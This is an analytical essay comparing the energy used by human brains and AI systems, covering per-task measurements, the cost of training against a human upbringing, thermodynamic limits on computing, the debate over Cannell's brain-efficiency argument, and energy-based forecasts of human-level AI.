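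Hausfather averaged about 20 prompts and 3 kilowatt-hours a day, enough to run a brain for 150 hours. For the AI to use no more energy than a person, each prompt would have had to replace nearly a full working day if we count only the brain's energy, or an hour and a half if we count the whole body's. Some prompts may well have replaced that much work, since on his busiest day several agents were working through a large geospatial analysis. He used others to make games with his daughter. He didn't estimate how long the work would have taken by hand, so we can't tell from his logs whether the AI used less energy than he would have. He is also a heavy user. He estimated that a typical session took about 600 watt-hours, compared with 41 in a similar analysis by another user, Simon Couch.

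### Checking the quality of the work

Unlike the comparisons above, *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the machine's work was as good as the person's. It also uses metered energy. The researchers gave five AI models 220 tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations. The tasks require finished products such as spreadsheets, presentations, reports and code. For each task, the researchers had a human expert's version and the time the expert took. An AI judge compared the two versions without being told which was which.

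The strongest of the five, GLM 5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, used an average of 0.430 million joules a task, or 119 watt-hours. It matched or beat the expert on 128 of the 220 tasks, which is 58 percent. The experts had spent about 3.2 hours on average on the tasks it matched. Failed attempts use energy as well, so the fair sum spreads the successes over every attempt:

0.58 × 3.2 hours ≈ 1.85 hours of expert work matched per attempt

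Brain: 1.85 hours × 20 W = 37 watt-hours

Whole body: 1.85 hours × 100 W = 185 watt-hours

GLM 5.2 therefore used about three times as much energy as the experts' brains and about two-thirds as much as their bodies. Working the same sum for separate fields from the published results shows how much the kind of work matters:

| Field | AI energy per attempt (watt-hours) | Expert hours matched per attempt | Brain energy for those hours | Body energy for those hours |
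|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 138 | 4.2 | 84 | 422 |
| Software development | 99 | 2.9 | 59 | 294 |
| Sales | 99 | 0.9 | 18 | 90 |
| Healthcare | 124 | 0.9 | 17 | 86 |
| All 220 tasks, weighted by economic importance | 119 | 1.85 | 37 | 185 |

The AI's energy use varies little from row to row, so most of the difference between fields comes from how often it succeeded and how long the experts needed. It did best on long jobs that it could usually finish, such as computer-aided design. In healthcare, it matched the expert only 28 percent of the time, and it used more energy than even the experts' whole bodies would have used on the work it matched. Each occupation had only five tasks, so the figures for single fields are rough.

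A smaller model can use nearly as little energy as a brain. Google's Gemma 4 31B used 27 watt-hours a task and saved about an hour of expert time, during which a brain uses 20 watt-hours. However, it did less of the work. Hardware also affects energy use. When Zeinali and colleagues ran another model on eight H100s instead of one, it used 3.2 times as much energy, finished 22 percent sooner, and produced work of nearly the same value.

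These results could overstate the AI's efficiency for several reasons. The meters covered the chips, processors and memory but not the cooling, which would add perhaps 13 percent by Bahi's allowance. The AI judge agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 comparisons. Someone also has to check which attempts failed. GLM 5.2 uses 66 watt-hours less per attempt than a person's whole body, so 40 minutes of checking by a person would cancel that saving.

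Many professionals now use AI, and they are harder to match. Zeinali and colleagues had other experts do the same tasks with Claude's help. These experts worked about 23 percent faster than the unaided ones, and GLM 5.2 equalled their work only about half as often. Each GLM 5.2 attempt therefore matched around 0.7 hours of expert time on average. It used nearly nine times as much energy as the experts' brains would in that time, and 1.7 times as much as their whole bodies would. These figures leave out the energy Claude used to help the experts, and including it would narrow the gap.

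### Which of the person's energy counts?

Counting the energy of the expert's body instead of just the brain reverses the result, and there are other ways to count it too. This table compares GLM 5.2's 119 watt-hours with different measures of the energy the expert used in 1.85 hours.

| What counts for the person | Watt-hours per hour of work | For 1.85 hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the extra energy of thinking hard | 1 | 1.9 | AI uses 64 times as much |
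| The brain | 20 | 37 | AI uses 3.2 times as much |
| The brain and a 30-watt laptop | 50 | 93 | AI uses 1.3 times as much |
| The whole body | 100 | 185 | Person uses 1.6 times as much |
| The whole body, including nights and days off | 487 | 900 | Person uses 7.6 times as much |

The top row uses Jamadar and colleagues' finding that demanding mental work raises the brain's energy use by only 5 percent. The bottom row divides the energy a worker's body uses in a year by 1,800 working hours. This counts the energy used during sleep, which seems fair because Google's figure for a prompt also counts the energy used by idle machines.

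The right row depends on the question. The brain row is right for an engineer comparing two computing devices. The top row, perhaps with the laptop added, is right for working out whether the world's energy use will rise when an AI takes over a task, because the person keeps eating and breathing either way. By that measure, agents almost always add to energy use. The lower rows cover the energy it takes to keep a worker alive, which is still used after an employer stops paying for it.

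Tomlinson and colleagues (2024) used an even wider boundary in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI than for humans*. They assigned a writer a share of the average person's yearly emissions, in proportion to the hours spent writing. An American's footprint is about 15 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, including driving, heating and everything else. At their assumed pace of 300 words an hour, a 250-word page takes 50 minutes and accounts for about 1.4 kilograms. They concluded that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less than a person per page of text, and 310 to 2,900 times less per illustration.

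The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show that giving the page to an AI would cut emissions by anything like that much. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledged that they had left out displaced workers and the extra use that cheap output encourages. A more basic problem is that nearly all of the 1.4 kilograms comes from activities unrelated to writing, such as driving home and heating the house, which the writer would still do. They also counted a page from a model and a page from a professional as the same product, without matching them for quality.

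The joules-per-word comparison favors the brain because it uses the speed of conversation. A person composing careful prose at 300 words an hour uses 240 joules a word instead of 6, counting only the brain. That is far more than a chat model uses per word.

### Twenty years of food

The other half of Altman's remark concerns learning. Twenty years is about 175,000 hours, which gives

Brain: 175,000 hours × 20 W ≈ 3.5 megawatt-hours

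Whole body: 175,000 hours × 100 W ≈ 17.5 megawatt-hours

Altman mentioned food, so he presumably meant the whole body. *A New Lens on the Sustainability of the AI Revolution* (2025) uses a world average of 2.9 kilowatt-hours a day per person, or 121 watts, which would raise the total to 21 megawatt-hours (21,000 kilowatt-hours). Any of these totals is modest, since an average American home uses 17.5 megawatt-hours of electricity in about a year and a half.

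Training a large model takes much more energy. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues estimated in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) that OpenAI used 1,287 megawatt-hours to train GPT-3, its main language model of 2020. That is about as much energy as 73 people get from food in 20 years, or as 367 human brains use in the same period.

For newer models a rough estimate has to start from the computation. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 operations. An H100 site sustains about 0.3 trillion operations per joule after allowing for idle time and cooling, and a site using Rubin chips at 8 bits sustains about 1.5 trillion. The training would take

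H100: 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.3 × 10^14 joules ≈ 93,000 megawatt-hours

Rubin: 10^26 ÷ (1.5 × 10^12) ≈ 6.7 × 10^13 joules ≈ 19,000 megawatt-hours

The first figure is the energy needed to raise about 5,300 people, and the second is enough for about 1,100. If Altman meant that raising one person takes energy on the same scale as training one leading model, he was wrong by a factor of a thousand or more.

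The match Olin-Ammentorp found between the energy used in 25 years of life and in training a 10-billion-parameter model holds only if the model is trained on about 400 billion tokens. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. At 0.3 trillion operations per joule, the 22 megawatt-hours used in those 25 years would power about 2.4 × 10^22 operations, enough to train the model on that much data. Training the same model on 10 trillion tokens would take 25 times as much energy as the 25 years of life.

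### Why training takes so much

Most of the difference comes from the amount of data. Imagine a child who hears speech at 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day, without a pause, for 20 years:

200 × 60 × 16 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.4 billion words

No real child hears anything close to 1.4 billion words. GPT-3 trained on more than 100 times that many, about 300 billion tokens, or 150 billion words at two tokens per word. Training energy rises in proportion to the data, so if GPT-3 could have learned as much from 1.4 billion words, its training would have used about 12 megawatt-hours, less than a human upbringing.

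Children learn from words, but also by seeing, touching, moving and asking questions. Fairly counted, all that information might exceed the text of the whole internet, although most of it has little to do with the facts and styles that GPT-3 learned. Children are also born with brains that evolution has prepared for learning. Still, the comparison does show that people learn language from far fewer words than models need.

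People can also learn one thing at a time. Olin-Ammentorp points out that the brain changes only the connections involved in an experience, while the usual training method adjusts every weight in a model, and researchers have not found an efficient way to make selective updates. At the whole-body rate, a person uses 1.7 watt-hours listening to a minute of explanation and may remember it for years. A model can immediately use a fact in its prompt, but it has to process the fact again in every later conversation. Hausfather's agent used most of its tokens on this sort of re-reading.

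### Should evolution count?

Altman also wanted to add the 100 billion people who came before. Suppose each of them lived for 50 years at 100 watts, using about 44 megawatt-hours. Those lives produced everyone alive today, so their energy should be divided among roughly 8 billion people:

100 billion × 44 megawatt-hours ÷ 8 billion ≈ 550 megawatt-hours each

Even with this share of human history added, a person's total is less than half the energy used to train GPT-3. Also counting the animals people evolved from could raise that total to almost any figure.

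There is a better reason to leave evolution out. Language models learn from what people have written, so the lives of everyone who worked out how to farm, count or do science contributed to the model as well. If that energy belongs in the human account, it belongs in the model's too, and adding it to both tells us nothing about which learns more efficiently. (Forecasters also use evolution to guess how much computation advanced AI might need, but that is a separate question.)

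### Sharing the cost of learning

The strongest argument on Altman's side is one he didn't make in these remarks. A company trains a model once and can then run any number of copies, while every person has to grow up individually. In December 2024 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT was handling a billion messages a day. If a model that took 93,000 megawatt-hours to train answered that many for a year, its training would add

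9.3 × 10^10 watt-hours ÷ 3.65 × 10^11 answers ≈ 0.25 watt-hours per answer

Counting the training would raise the total energy for an answer from about 0.34 watt-hours to about 0.6.

A person uses 17.5 megawatt-hours while growing up. Spread over a 45-year career at 1,800 hours a year, that comes to 216 watt-hours for each hour worked, on top of the 100 watt-hours the body uses during that hour. Including the energy used in learning therefore triples the human figure but less than doubles the figure for a popular chat model. This makes the model look better against a person, whereas the critics Altman was answering tend to assume that counting training makes it look worse.

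AI's energy advantage depends on heavy use. If a specialised model took 93 gigawatt-hours to train and answered only a million questions before it was retired, training would add 93,000 watt-hours to each answer, more than a person's body uses in a month. Even a popular model may be replaced within a year. If it were replaced after three months at a billion messages a day, the same training energy would add about 1 watt-hour to each answer, three times the energy used to produce the answer.

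## How close is the brain to the physical limits of computing?

Physics sets a minimum energy for certain steps of computing. Published estimates of the brain's energy use range from 1.3 to about 100 billion times that minimum, mostly because researchers disagree about what counts as a step. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, has argued that the brain is close to the practical limit. If he is right, conventional machines can't do much more computing per joule than a brain does, and Cannell thinks this makes a sudden leap in AI ability less likely.

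### What the 20 watts pay for

A neuron uses energy even when it is silent, because ions (charged atoms) keep leaking through its outer membrane and it has to pump them back to maintain the voltage across it. Spikes and signals arriving at synapses also let through bursts of ions, which the pumps then have to move back.

In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, Attwell and Laughlin (2001) estimated how rodent grey matter uses its signalling energy. Spikes accounted for 47 percent, the effects of glutamate (a common chemical signal) on receiving neurons for 34 percent, maintaining neurons' resting voltage for 13 percent, and recycling glutamate for 3 percent. They also calculated that one extra spike per second from every cortical neuron would use another 145 millilitres of oxygen an hour per 100 grams of grey matter. At roughly 20 joules per millilitre, that is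 0.8 watts per 100 grams. By comparison, the whole human brain averages about 1.4 watts per 100 grams.

Lennie's *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (2003) adapted this analysis to the larger neurons of the human cortex. Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* gives the resulting shares of energy use: 28 percent for keeping neurons at their resting voltage, 10 percent for doing the same for glia, 13 percent for spikes, and about 1 percent for releasing and recycling chemical signals. Nearly half is left for other uses, including general cell upkeep. The share for spikes is smaller than in Attwell and Laughlin's analysis, partly because they divided up only the signalling energy and partly because the neurons in their analysis fired more often.

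By Lennie's breakdown of the brain's energy use, a 20-watt brain uses about 7.6 watts just to keep its cells ready to signal and 2.6 watts on spikes. That helps explain why hard thinking raises the total by only 5 percent, as Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025) reported in *The metabolic costs of cognition*.

Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, divided the energy budget another way. They counted combining inputs inside a neuron as computation, and sending spikes and releasing chemical signals as communication. Computation used about 0.1 watts and communication about 3.5 watts.

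Chips also use a lot of energy to move data. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures of 20 femtojoules (20 × 10^-15 joules) for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, about 64,000 times as much. That ratio is for a single fetch, and a chip can use fetched data many times, whereas the brain's ratio of 35 covers everything the cortex does. The two ratios therefore don't show that chips are 1,800 times worse than brains at communication.

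The brain is 200 times closer to a physical limit by a calculation that counts only the 0.1 watts it uses for computation than by one that counts all 20 watts.

### The Landauer limit for a brain

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit must release some heat. Before the erasure the bit could be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total number of possible states to fall, so the surroundings have to make up the difference by taking in heat. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, this gives

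1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3.0 × 10^-21 joules per bit

20 W ÷ (3.0 × 10^-21 J) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

Sandberg instead gives 1.3 × 10^-21 joules, and so gets 1.6 × 10^22 erasures a second. His energy figure is too low by a factor of 2.3. The formula produces it if the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301) is used instead of the natural logarithm (0.693).

The 7 × 10^21 figure is an upper limit that a brain could reach only by using all of its energy to erase bits and wasting none. Real neurons use far more energy per signal. Sandberg quotes figures from Karlheinz Meier of 10^-14 joules for one synaptic transmission and 10^-10 joules for one spike, which are about 3 million and 30 billion times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit.

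A brain could still be close to the limit if each of those signals did the work of millions of erasures. Any claim that the brain runs at some percentage of the limit therefore depends on a number that nobody has measured:

share of limit = operations per second × erasures per operation × 3.0 × 10^-21 J ÷ 20 W

The next table shows how much that number matters. All rows use the corrected value for one erasure.

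| What the brain is assumed to erase | Erasures per second | Energy used ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One bit per spike | 10^11 | 67 billion |
| One bit per synaptic event | 10^14 | 67 million |
| One bit per FLOP in a detailed simulation of every synapse | 10^21 | 7 |
| Whatever makes the brain 79 percent efficient | 5 × 10^21 | 1.3 |

The cases that assume one bit per spike and one bit per FLOP come from Sandberg. He took the per-spike figure from a study of a simple model neuron, which lost about one bit of information about its past with each spike. Combined with his lower value for an erasure, that figure put the brain about 11 orders of magnitude from "thermodynamic perfection".

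For the simulation, he gave each of a neuron's 8,000 synapses its own set of Hodgkin-Huxley equations, at 1.2 million FLOP/s, and concluded that synapses are "fairly computationally efficient". But he pointed out that Izhikevich's simpler model might be enough, and using it would make the brain look about 90 times less efficient.

The 79 percent figure comes from Ma and Guo, who offer it as support for their estimate that the brain performs 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It can't support that estimate, because it depends on it. At 20 watts, 79 percent implies about 850 erasures per operation. Erasing all 192 bits that each operation handles in their formula would take 3.6 watts, or 18 percent of the brain's power, so reaching 79 percent would require either more erasures or a smaller power budget. If the brain performs only 10^15 FLOP/s, even 850 erasures per operation would put it at about 0.01 percent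 of the limit.

The physicist David Wolpert expected evolution to have made brains energy-efficient, given how much energy they use. But in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), he said scientists are "basically clueless" about how the brain computes and so can't yet state the efficiency problem precisely.

### Cannell's argument

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell (2022) tried to get around this problem by working out the minimum requirements for a brain-like computer. He was answering the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had put the brain about six orders of magnitude from the limits of efficiency. Cannell reasoned that such a gap would leave room for hardware to improve about a millionfold after machines had matched the brain. That might take two decades at the usual pace, or far less if AI systems designed the hardware. He called the faster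 scenario a hard takeoff, and argued against it roughly as follows.

1. A reliable bit costs more than the Landauer minimum. At about 0.02 electronvolts, close to the minimum at room temperature, a switch is wrong about half the time. (An electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules.) At 0.1 electronvolts it is wrong once in 100 times, and at 1 electronvolt once in 10^25.

2. Wires pay this price over and over. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which uses up to 1 electronvolt to pass a bit along. This comes to about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, or 10 at low voltage with heavy error correction. Sending 10 bits a second along all of the brain's wiring would take about a watt.

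3. Synapses need a similar amount. He treats a synaptic event as a multiplication with up to 8 bits of precision, which the brain performs with continuously varying signals instead of digits. That takes around 100,000 charged particles at 0.1 electronvolts each, or 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain.

4. The brain is therefore within a factor of ten or so of the practical limit for a computer of its size. Cannell gives it a budget of 10 watts.

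5. Conventional chips face the same limits and are only 10 to 100 times away from them, so they can't end up far ahead of the brain per joule.

6. The brain's wiring and learning are efficient too. People recognise objects in a tenth of a second to a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred steps between groups of neurons. Deep learning, the method behind current AI, has also arrived at similar designs.

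7. Matching the brain will therefore use up most of the available improvement, and a hard takeoff is less likely.

By the same reasoning, a machine that thinks faster than a brain has to use more power. Cannell estimated that a brain-like computer drawing 10 watts at a thousand steps a second would draw 10 kilowatts at a million steps a second.

In a later exchange, he said he expected smooth but "crazy transformative" progress leading to a singularity in about 2048, so he was not predicting that AI would stall.

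### Does the physics hold up?

In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered a prize for checking Cannell's technical claims. The contest drew more than 100 detailed comments.

In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disputed Cannell's claim that losses in chip wiring are already about as low as they can go. Suppose a chip takes a tenth of a nanosecond to raise the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long. The signal travels so fast that the voltage rises along the whole wire at practically the same time. Neighbouring stretches of wire never hold different bits, so the wire doesn't copy or erase anything on the way, and Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy loss per nanometre.

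Ege Erdil, another participant, suggested looking for an ordinary cable that broke Cannell's bound. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reproduces the calculation that followed, for 100 metres of rigid coaxial cable. With 1 watt going in, 94 milliwatts come out and 906 turn into heat. The standard formula for a noisy channel allows 160 billion bits a second at that signal strength, so the loss is

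0.906 W ÷ (1.6 × 10^11 bits per second) ÷ 100,000 mm ≈ 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre

This is less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure. He answered that in larger wires each tile should be as long as the distance an electron travels between collisions, and that the model then fits coaxial cable. Byrnes thought these details about electrons didn't matter once an engineer knew a wire's resistance, capacitance and inductance. Adjusting the tile to suit the wire also makes the model look less like a law of physics.

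Cannell's 100 femtojoules per millimetre is nevertheless a good estimate for the wires in present chips. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives their capacitance as about 2 picofarads per centimetre, which has hardly changed since 2007. The energy needed to charge a wire is half the capacitance times the square of the voltage, or 100 femtojoules per millimetre at 1 volt. At 0.1 volts it is 1 femtojoule, while Cannell's tiles give 10. The two methods agree at 1 volt, where he started, but diverge as the voltage falls, and engineers would have to lower the voltage to save energy.

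The dispute about reliability was over what happens to a bit's energy after use. In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil argued that a computer may need 1 electronvolt to hold a bit steady but doesn't have to turn all of it into heat. Thermodynamics requires the loss of only kT ln 2, however reliable the bit is, and a suitable machine could recover the rest. Cannell replied that every conventional chip turns all of that energy into heat, as a brain does, and that he had been writing only about computers of that kind. He agreed that he should have said "limits for conventional computation".

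DaemonicSigil also questioned Cannell's estimate of the energy a synapse needs to multiply. Cannell's method gives about 6,000 electronvolts, while a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers has to erase at most 16 bits, which takes about 0.32 electronvolts at the physical limit. Yudkowsky pointed out that a synaptic signal involves around 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter and thousands of ions, which the cell then has to pump back, and he couldn't see how such a process could be within a factor of 1,000 of the limit. Cannell answered that a synapse does much more than switch a bit. It stores a weight, multiplies by it and updates it, and he thought any device doing all of this reliably would need a lot of charge. The disagreement therefore depends on the missing number in the formula above, because the brain looks efficient only if a machine would have to do all of that work too.

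Computers could avoid most of these losses by not erasing bits. This approach, called reversible computing, keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so the machine can recover its energy. DaemonicSigil added that superconducting or optical links can carry bits with almost no loss. Cannell thought that optical parts were too large for the short connections inside a chip and that superconductors were impractical. He also thought that reversible machines have to store their intermediate results and are very sensitive to noise, because they don't clear errors as they go. He noted that almost nobody was working on them.

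Those are reasonable grounds for expecting ordinary chips to dominate for years, but they are weaker evidence against the leap that worries Yudkowsky, which involves an AI that is better than people at inventing hardware. Thermodynamics doesn't rule out such an AI making reversible computing work.

Cooling a computer on Earth does not lower the minimum energy it needs once refrigeration is counted. Sandberg wrote that very cold computers could do much better than a brain, and the Landauer minimum at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, 77 kelvins, is only a quarter of its value at 300 kelvins, about room temperature. But a refrigerator then has to move the heat into the room, and even an ideal one uses 2.9 joules for every joule it removes, which cancels the gain exactly. Cooling reduces the total only in places that are already cold, such as deep space. On Earth, the main reason to cool a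 computer is to use superconductors.

Gietelink Oldenziel had given a talk on Cannell's views before the contest, and it left him much more sceptical. He called the tile model "likely invalid", though he described himself as a layman and still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

### Would an efficient brain prevent a sudden leap?

Even if Cannell is right about energy, his conclusion also depends on AI improving mainly by getting more operations from each joule. Byrnes listed three faster routes: better code, more or better training, and more chips. He left out better chips because a hard takeoff would happen within days or months, and a new generation of chips takes longer to make. This makes the brain's efficiency weaker evidence for or against a sudden leap. Even if the brain were a million times less efficient than the physical limit, nobody could build the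 better hardware in a month.

Cannell expected the brain's software to be near its best too, because evolution shaped the brain's wiring and learning along with its cells. He took deep learning's resemblance to the brain as confirmation, but admitted that his argument about software was "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware.

One problem with it is that evolution could use only methods that suit slow neurons. A commenter on his article imagined an image-processing method that needs few operations but must run 1,000 of them in sequence. At about 10 milliseconds a step, a brain would take ten seconds to recognise a face, while a chip could finish in a tiny fraction of a second.

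People also differ greatly in ability even though their brains use about the same amount of power. Another commenter cited the mathematician John von Neumann as proof that a brain can be far more productive without using more energy. Cannell denied that the difference amounted to orders of magnitude, but even a smaller difference shows that ability depends on much more than power consumption.

Events since 2022 count against Cannell's view of software. He estimated from the trends of the time that language models would need somewhat more than 10^14 parameters, about as many as the brain has synapses, to roughly match humans on benchmarks. The largest models have a little over a hundredth that many, and current models match or beat professionals on many tasks. Google's 33-fold cut in energy per prompt in a single year is further evidence. Chips improve by 30 to 40 percent a year, so more than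 a 20-fold saving must have come from other sources, such as smaller models and better use of the hardware.

Energy is also a small part of the cost of intelligent work. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, powering a 20-watt brain would cost about $18 a year. Byrnes remarked that electricity for a machine drawing 1,000 times as much power as a brain would still cost less than his local minimum wage. Such a machine would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at the same price. Hardware also costs more than electricity. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 bought for $30,000 in 2023 would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years.

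Cannell accepted most of this. He estimated that, with the right software, about 1,000 graphics chips could run 1,000 human-level agents sharing one set of weights, at around 1 kilowatt each, or 100 times his figure for the brain. He put power and cooling at $2,000 a year per agent, and hardware rental at $5,000 to $20,000 a year, including power. At those prices the agents would have little or no advantage over low-paid manual workers, but could be perhaps ten times cheaper than programmers and researchers. He agreed that energy would probably not tightly constrain the first such systems, though he expected it to limit their number and to matter a great deal for robots.

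### How much further can chips go?

Erdil's paper with Ho and Besiroglu gives the most explicit estimate of the room left for conventional chips. It covers CMOS, the type of transistor circuit in nearly all processors. They split the energy of one 4-bit operation into a part for switching transistors and a part for charging the wires between them:

energy = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

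They then gave each quantity a range for the best chip that engineers might ever build.

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules |
| Switches, and wires charged, per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads |
| Average length of a wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The minimum of 30 switches comes from a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which change state in a typical cycle. The maximum allows for control circuits and other overheads. Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, with a typical error of a factor of five either way.

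Because the work of multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, they divided by 16 to get the limit for 16-bit numbers, 2.9 × 10^14. That is about 207 times the H100's efficiency. Nvidia's Rubin has used up little of this margin. If it draws 2,300 watts, the central estimate leaves room for efficiency to improve about 170 times at 16 bits, 155 times at 8 bits and 310 times at 4 bits. If efficiency improves by 30 to 40 percent a year, chips would use up the 8-bit margin in 15 to 19 years. At the 5 percent a year that Nvidia has managed with 16-bit numbers since the H100, the 16-bit margin would last about a century.

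The 8-bit limit, about 1.2 × 10^15 operations per joule, also allows a test of Cannell's claim that conventional machines can't far exceed the brain. If the brain's work takes 10^15 FLOP/s, the best possible chip would be about 24 times as efficient as a brain. That ratio rises to more than 2,000 if the work takes 10^13 FLOP/s and falls to about a quarter if it takes 10^17. Cannell preferred figures of 10^14 to 10^15, which by this estimate would make the best chip 24 to 240 times as efficient as the brain. He was too confident in putting the gap at about ten, but he was much closer to this range than Yudkowsky, who put it at a million, at least for machines of the present kind.

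How much more efficient chips can become depends heavily on voltage. Lowering it from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 would cut the energy lost in wires by a factor of 49. Ho and colleagues also cite researchers who think practical chips need at least 0.5 volts, and lowering the voltage to that level would only halve the loss. Cannell relied on a more pessimistic study, which implied that chips would end up only about three times as efficient as those of 2021. Nvidia's Rubin already does more than twice as many 16-bit operations per joule as its A100 of 2020, so if that study is right, most of the improvement has already happened.

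Ho and colleagues left out reversible, analogue and optical computing, as well as chips that compute inside their memory, so hardware built more like a brain could exceed the limit they calculated. Ordinary chips will probably fall short of it, because the calculation includes the short wires inside an arithmetic unit but not the long ones to separate memory, where an AI chip can spend much of its energy.

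## How did efficiency gaps become dates for human-level AI?

The clearest case is Krauss's 2015 calculation, which compared a 10-watt brain with a machine drawing over 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of all the power humanity was using. He calculated that closing this gap would take 40 doublings at three years each, or 120 years. He gave no source for the 10-terawatt figure.

Krauss was explaining why he didn't share most worries about AI. He saw no obstacle in principle to a self-aware machine, but thought it would need a very different architecture from that of current computers. Each doubling takes a fairly radical change in technology, and he found 40 in a row "extremely unlikely" without a new way of computing. His figure of 120 years therefore depended on the trend continuing.

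### Sandberg's reply

Anders Sandberg answered a year later in *Energetics of the brain and AI*. Some of his objections don't involve arithmetic. He argues that few AI developers think they have to keep current architectures, and that a machine probably doesn't need consciousness to be good at reaching its goals. He adds that most people who worry about superintelligence don't claim it will come soon, but think making it safe is hard enough to be a problem whenever it comes.

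He then worked backwards from the 10 terawatts to see how much computing Krauss must have attributed to the brain. At 25 nanojoules per operation, Sandberg's average for the computers then in use, the answer is

10^13 W ÷ (2.5 × 10^-8 J) = 4 × 10^20 operations per second

For graphics chips, at one nanojoule per operation, the figure rises to 10^22. Most estimates in the roadmap Sandberg had written with Bostrom were lower. The nearest match he could find came from Paul Thagard, who suggested that even single protein molecules might count as computing elements. Sandberg also pointed out that graphics chips could already transcribe speech fairly well, which is a small part of what a brain does but surely more than the hundred-billionth these figures would imply.

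A footnote in his reply makes the mismatch larger. Nvidia's Titan X, a graphics card of the time, performed 6.2 trillion FLOP/s on 250 watts, or 0.04 nanojoules per operation. Ten terawatts of such cards would deliver 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP/s, which is 2.5 million times the top of Carlsmith's range. That is within a factor of two of what the Blue Brain simulation would need to simulate a whole human brain in real time. Krauss may therefore have had a detailed simulation in mind.

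Sandberg's correction to the growth rate was less successful. He replaced Krauss's doubling time of three years with a less accurate one of 1.57 years, from a 2011 study by the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and colleagues. That rate described the half-century before 2000. Koomey reported in "Efficiency's brief reprieve" (2015) that efficiency at full output had doubled only every 2.7 years since 2000. A later article in *Electronic Design* gave 2.6 years for computers in general and 2.9 for servers between 2009 and 2016. Efficiency in typical use was still doubling every 1.5 to 1.7 years, but mainly because laptops and office servers were wasting less power while idle. That does little for AI chips, which operators try to keep busy.

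Sandberg's most important objection was that a person and a machine need not use the same energy for the same mental task. He expected simpler models of neurons to cut energy use by about two orders of magnitude, and special-purpose chips to cut it by another one or two. A machine can also do a task in a different way. Sorting a list of a thousand items takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. A 20-watt brain would use 72,000 joules on the task, while a 100-watt computer would use 0.1 joules even if it took a millisecond. Sandberg concluded that the brain's energy use proves only that a system that efficient can exist, and that other systems could be far more or far less efficient.

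People are unusually bad at sorting, so it was weak evidence about writing or planning. Measurements of recent models are better evidence, and they support him. An ordinary chat answer takes about as much energy as a person's brain uses while speaking it, while a day's work with coding agents takes 13 times the energy a brain uses in eight hours.

### Redoing the sum

The next table applies three doubling times to three gaps. The middle row is the gap between Krauss's 10-watt brain and a set of Titan X cards running at 10^15 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to do a brain's work. The cards would draw 40 kilowatts, 4,000 times as much as the brain. The last row is the 35-fold gap between a 20-watt brain and Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip at 16-bit precision.

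| Gap | Doublings | Wait at 1.57 years each | At 2.7 years | At 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 (Krauss, 2015) | 40 | 63 years | 108 years | 120 years |
| 4,000 (Titan X, 2015) | 12 | 19 years | 32 years | 36 years |
| 35 (H100, 2022) | 5 | 8 years | 14 years | 15 years |

Replacing Krauss's implied brain figure with 10^15 FLOP/s, without changing his growth rate, would shorten his 120-year estimate by 84 years and put parity around 2051. Starting from the H100 instead would put parity between 2030 and 2037.

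Even a small efficiency gap gives a late date if efficiency improves slowly enough. Nvidia's chips have gained only about 5 percent a year at 16 bits since the H100, and at that pace a 35-fold gap would take almost 70 years to close.

### Does a machine have to match the brain's power use?

Even if Krauss was right about both the 10 terawatts and the three years, a machine could be useful long before it ran on 10 watts. This table keeps his figures but relaxes the 10-watt requirement, and it assumes electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour.

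| Requirement | Power allowed | Doublings | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use no more power than a brain | 10 watts | 40 | 120 years |
| Use less than $50 of electricity an hour | 500 kilowatts | 24 | 73 years |
| Run on the output of one large power station | 1 gigawatt | 13 | 40 years |

If one power station is an acceptable supply, requiring energy parity with the brain accounts for 80 of the 120 years. One power station seems acceptable for the first such machine, though a gigawatt would cost $100,000 an hour.

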